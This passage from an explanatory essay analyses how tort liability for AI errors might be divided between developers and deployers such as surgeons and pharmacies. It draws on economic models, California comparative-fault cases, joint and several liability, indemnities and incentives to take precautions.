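De Chiara and colleagues use these values and a formula for the firm's costs in one of their illustrations. The table shows the results at three starting levels of reliability. The net benefit is the value of the operations minus all harm, checking costs and spending by the firm.

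| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Final reliability | Surgeon checks? | Chance of harm | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Surgeon | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | AI firm | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Surgeon | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | AI firm | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Surgeon | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | AI firm | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

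If the surgeon is liable, she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, but the firm spends nothing on reliability, because she can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the firm is liable, it improves the system, but the surgeon stops checking, since she now risks only her reputation if an operation fails.

At 50% reliability, the surgeon's checks are worth more than the firm's improvements, so making her liable is better. At 80%, making the firm liable is better, even though more patients come to harm, because the improved system lets more successful operations go ahead. At 90%, she wouldn't check under either rule, so making her liable gains nothing. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

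With different values, the surgeon may check even when the firm is liable, because a failure would badly damage her reputation. The better she is at catching hallucinations, the weaker the firm's incentive to make the system reliable. If she catches 80% of them, each improvement in reliability saves the firm only a fifth as much in damages as it would if she caught none. In other cases, she may refuse to use the system at all, because she knows she won't find checking worthwhile once the firm is liable and she doesn't want to risk her reputation on unchecked answers.

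Without liability, the surgeon would be as careless as when only the firm is liable, and the firm would invest as little as when only the surgeon is liable. Splitting the damages is a compromise, since a larger share for the surgeon encourages her to check but discourages the firm from investing.

A more promising idea is to make the surgeon liable unless she checks, and the firm liable if she does. This can get both to take care, but it also encourages pointless checks. If a court can't tell what a check revealed, the surgeon may do one only to shift the liability, then operate regardless of what she finds. And once the system is so reliable that she doesn't bother to check, the firm is never liable and has no reason to improve it. Courts would also need proof that the check took place, which may be hard to get. For example, software can easily record that a pharmacist clicked "approve",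 but not that she read the dose.

The conflict largely disappears if the surgeon can see how reliable the system is. She will then pay more for a more reliable one, and making her liable gives both sides the right incentives. Publishing trustworthy test results could therefore create some of the incentives that liability would otherwise have to create.

This analysis assumes that the surgeon estimates every probability correctly. A real doctor may stop checking after fifty good answers in a row, even if she would be liable for an error in the fifty-first. This is a reason to keep some pressure on the firm even when the calculation supports making the doctor liable.

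### Dividing the loss

When two companies should both have done more, a court has to divide the loss between them. Fixed shares weaken both companies' incentives. If each pays half of any loss, however careful it was, a measure that costs 40 and prevents 60 of harm saves the company that takes it only 30, so neither will take it. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, explain that a party has the right incentive only if it is liable for all the extra harm it causes. They consider an operator that buys technology from a supplier, such as a French power company and the maker of its turbines, and argue that the best division also depends on what each can afford to pay and on their bargaining power.

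Negligence rules can avoid the problem of fixed shares. A company that meets the required standard owes nothing, so meeting it saves the company its whole share of the loss. This depends on the court setting a sensible standard for each company, which requires applying the marginal rule again.

Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's responsibility. *Safeway Stores, Inc. v. Nest-Kart* (1978) is a close comparison for a deployer and a developer. A shopping cart broke in a Safeway supermarket and injured a customer's foot. The jury found the manufacturer, Nest-Kart, strictly liable because the cart was defective, and found that Safeway had also been negligent. It awarded $25,000 and put 80% of the fault on Safeway. The trial judge thought the law required an equal split, but the Supreme Court of California allowed the jury's division, so Safeway owed $20,000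 and Nest-Kart $5,000.

Critics had objected that nobody can compare negligence with strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. The court replied that juries manage it in practice. It added that if only negligent companies could share a loss this way, a careless manufacturer would often be better off than a careful one.

The court discussed an earlier case in which Ford had told its dealers to recall cars with faulty brake lights. A dealer and a leasing agency failed to recall one of the cars, and it crashed. The old rule did not allow the $72,000 settlement to be split, and Ford bore all of it. The judges in that case would have preferred both sides to pay something, to encourage responsibility at every stage of the sale. The same reasoning applies when a developer warns a pharmacy about wrong doses and the pharmacy ignores the warning.

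Comparative fault doesn't settle who covers the share of a party that can't pay. In *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager had crushed his spine in a motorcycle race, and an organiser wanted to pay only its own share of the damages. The Supreme Court of California kept joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any party whose negligence helped cause a single injury. A party that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the others.

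Suppose a court awards $1 million for a child's injury and assigns 20% of the fault to the developer and 80% to a pharmacy that has only $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $900,000 and the family recovers everything. If each company owes only its own share, the developer pays $200,000 and the family is $700,000 short.

Joint and several liability gives the developer a reason to require its customers to carry insurance, or to refuse to supply a pharmacy that takes no precautions. It may also discourage the developer from supplying small, honest customers. The pharmacy's own incentive to take precautions is weak under either rule, because it can't lose more than $100,000.

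Many US states, including California, have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s. According to Jacob and Lovat, most no longer apply it to non-economic damage. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that such reforms were accompanied by fewer accidental deaths, which is consistent with people taking more care when they can't rely on others to pay. The study covers accidents in general, so it is only a weak guide to AI. *Joint Tortfeasors*, an encyclopedia chapter, concludes that neither rule is always better at deterring harm, and that which one is better depends on how much the defendants can pay.

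Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may suit harms that don't depend on context, such as AI-generated child abuse images, because it gives everyone in the production chain a reason to prevent them. If a small nonprofit published a contaminated dataset and couldn't pay the damages, the companies that trained on it would have to, which gives them a strong reason to scan the images themselves.

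Companies can also divide losses by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers whom copyright owners sued over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues argue that such a promise, called an indemnity, can attract customers and commit the company to improving its product, since it will pay for the failures. Indemnities work best when the parties know which of them can prevent the harm more cheaply.

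An indemnity can also put the loss on the wrong party. A powerful developer might require every small deployer to cover its losses, including losses that only better training could prevent. The developer would then have less reason to improve the training, at least until a deployer ran out of money. Victims have no say in these contracts, so a court should let them sue the developer directly and leave the companies to settle the indemnity between themselves.

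### Relying on somebody else

The main objection to sharing a duty is that each party may leave the work to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety". Suppose either a developer or a pharmacy could prevent an expected loss of 100 by spending 60. Neither knows the other's costs, so neither can predict which one a court would call the cheaper avoider. If each thinks it has an even chance of having to pay for the loss, it expects to lose 50 and won't spend 60 to avoid that. Neither acts, although either could have saved 40 overall.

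This happens even though the court plans to put the whole loss on the least cost avoider. So the objection also applies to the single-avoider approach whenever the parties can't tell in advance who the avoider is.

One solution is to fine a party that fails to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. If a regulator would fine the pharmacy 70 for not checking doses, the pharmacy will spend 60 on the check whatever it expects the developer to do. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines work better than liability here, though they acknowledge that they are describing an ideal regulator, and a real one may give in to industry pressure. Another solution is to let a party that takes care recover some of the cost from the other. If the pharmacy could recover 30 of its 60, it would pay a net 30 to avoid an expected loss of 50.

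Unlike strangers about to collide, developers and deployers can agree in advance who will do what. A contract might require the developer to test the model on children's doses and report the error rate, and the pharmacy to compare every answer with its records. The pharmacy then has less reason to assume that the developer has already solved the problem.

A law that only required the two companies to "share responsibility" would encourage each to wait for the other to act. Separate duties avoid this, because a court can ask whether the developer trained and tested the model carefully and, separately, whether the pharmacy checked the doses. Each company's precautions still affect how much harm the other's can prevent. If the pharmacy's check catches 95% of wrong doses, better training prevents only a twentieth as much harm at that pharmacy as it would without the check. But the developer may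 sell the same model to hundreds of companies that check nothing, and a court should also count the harm that better training would prevent in their products.
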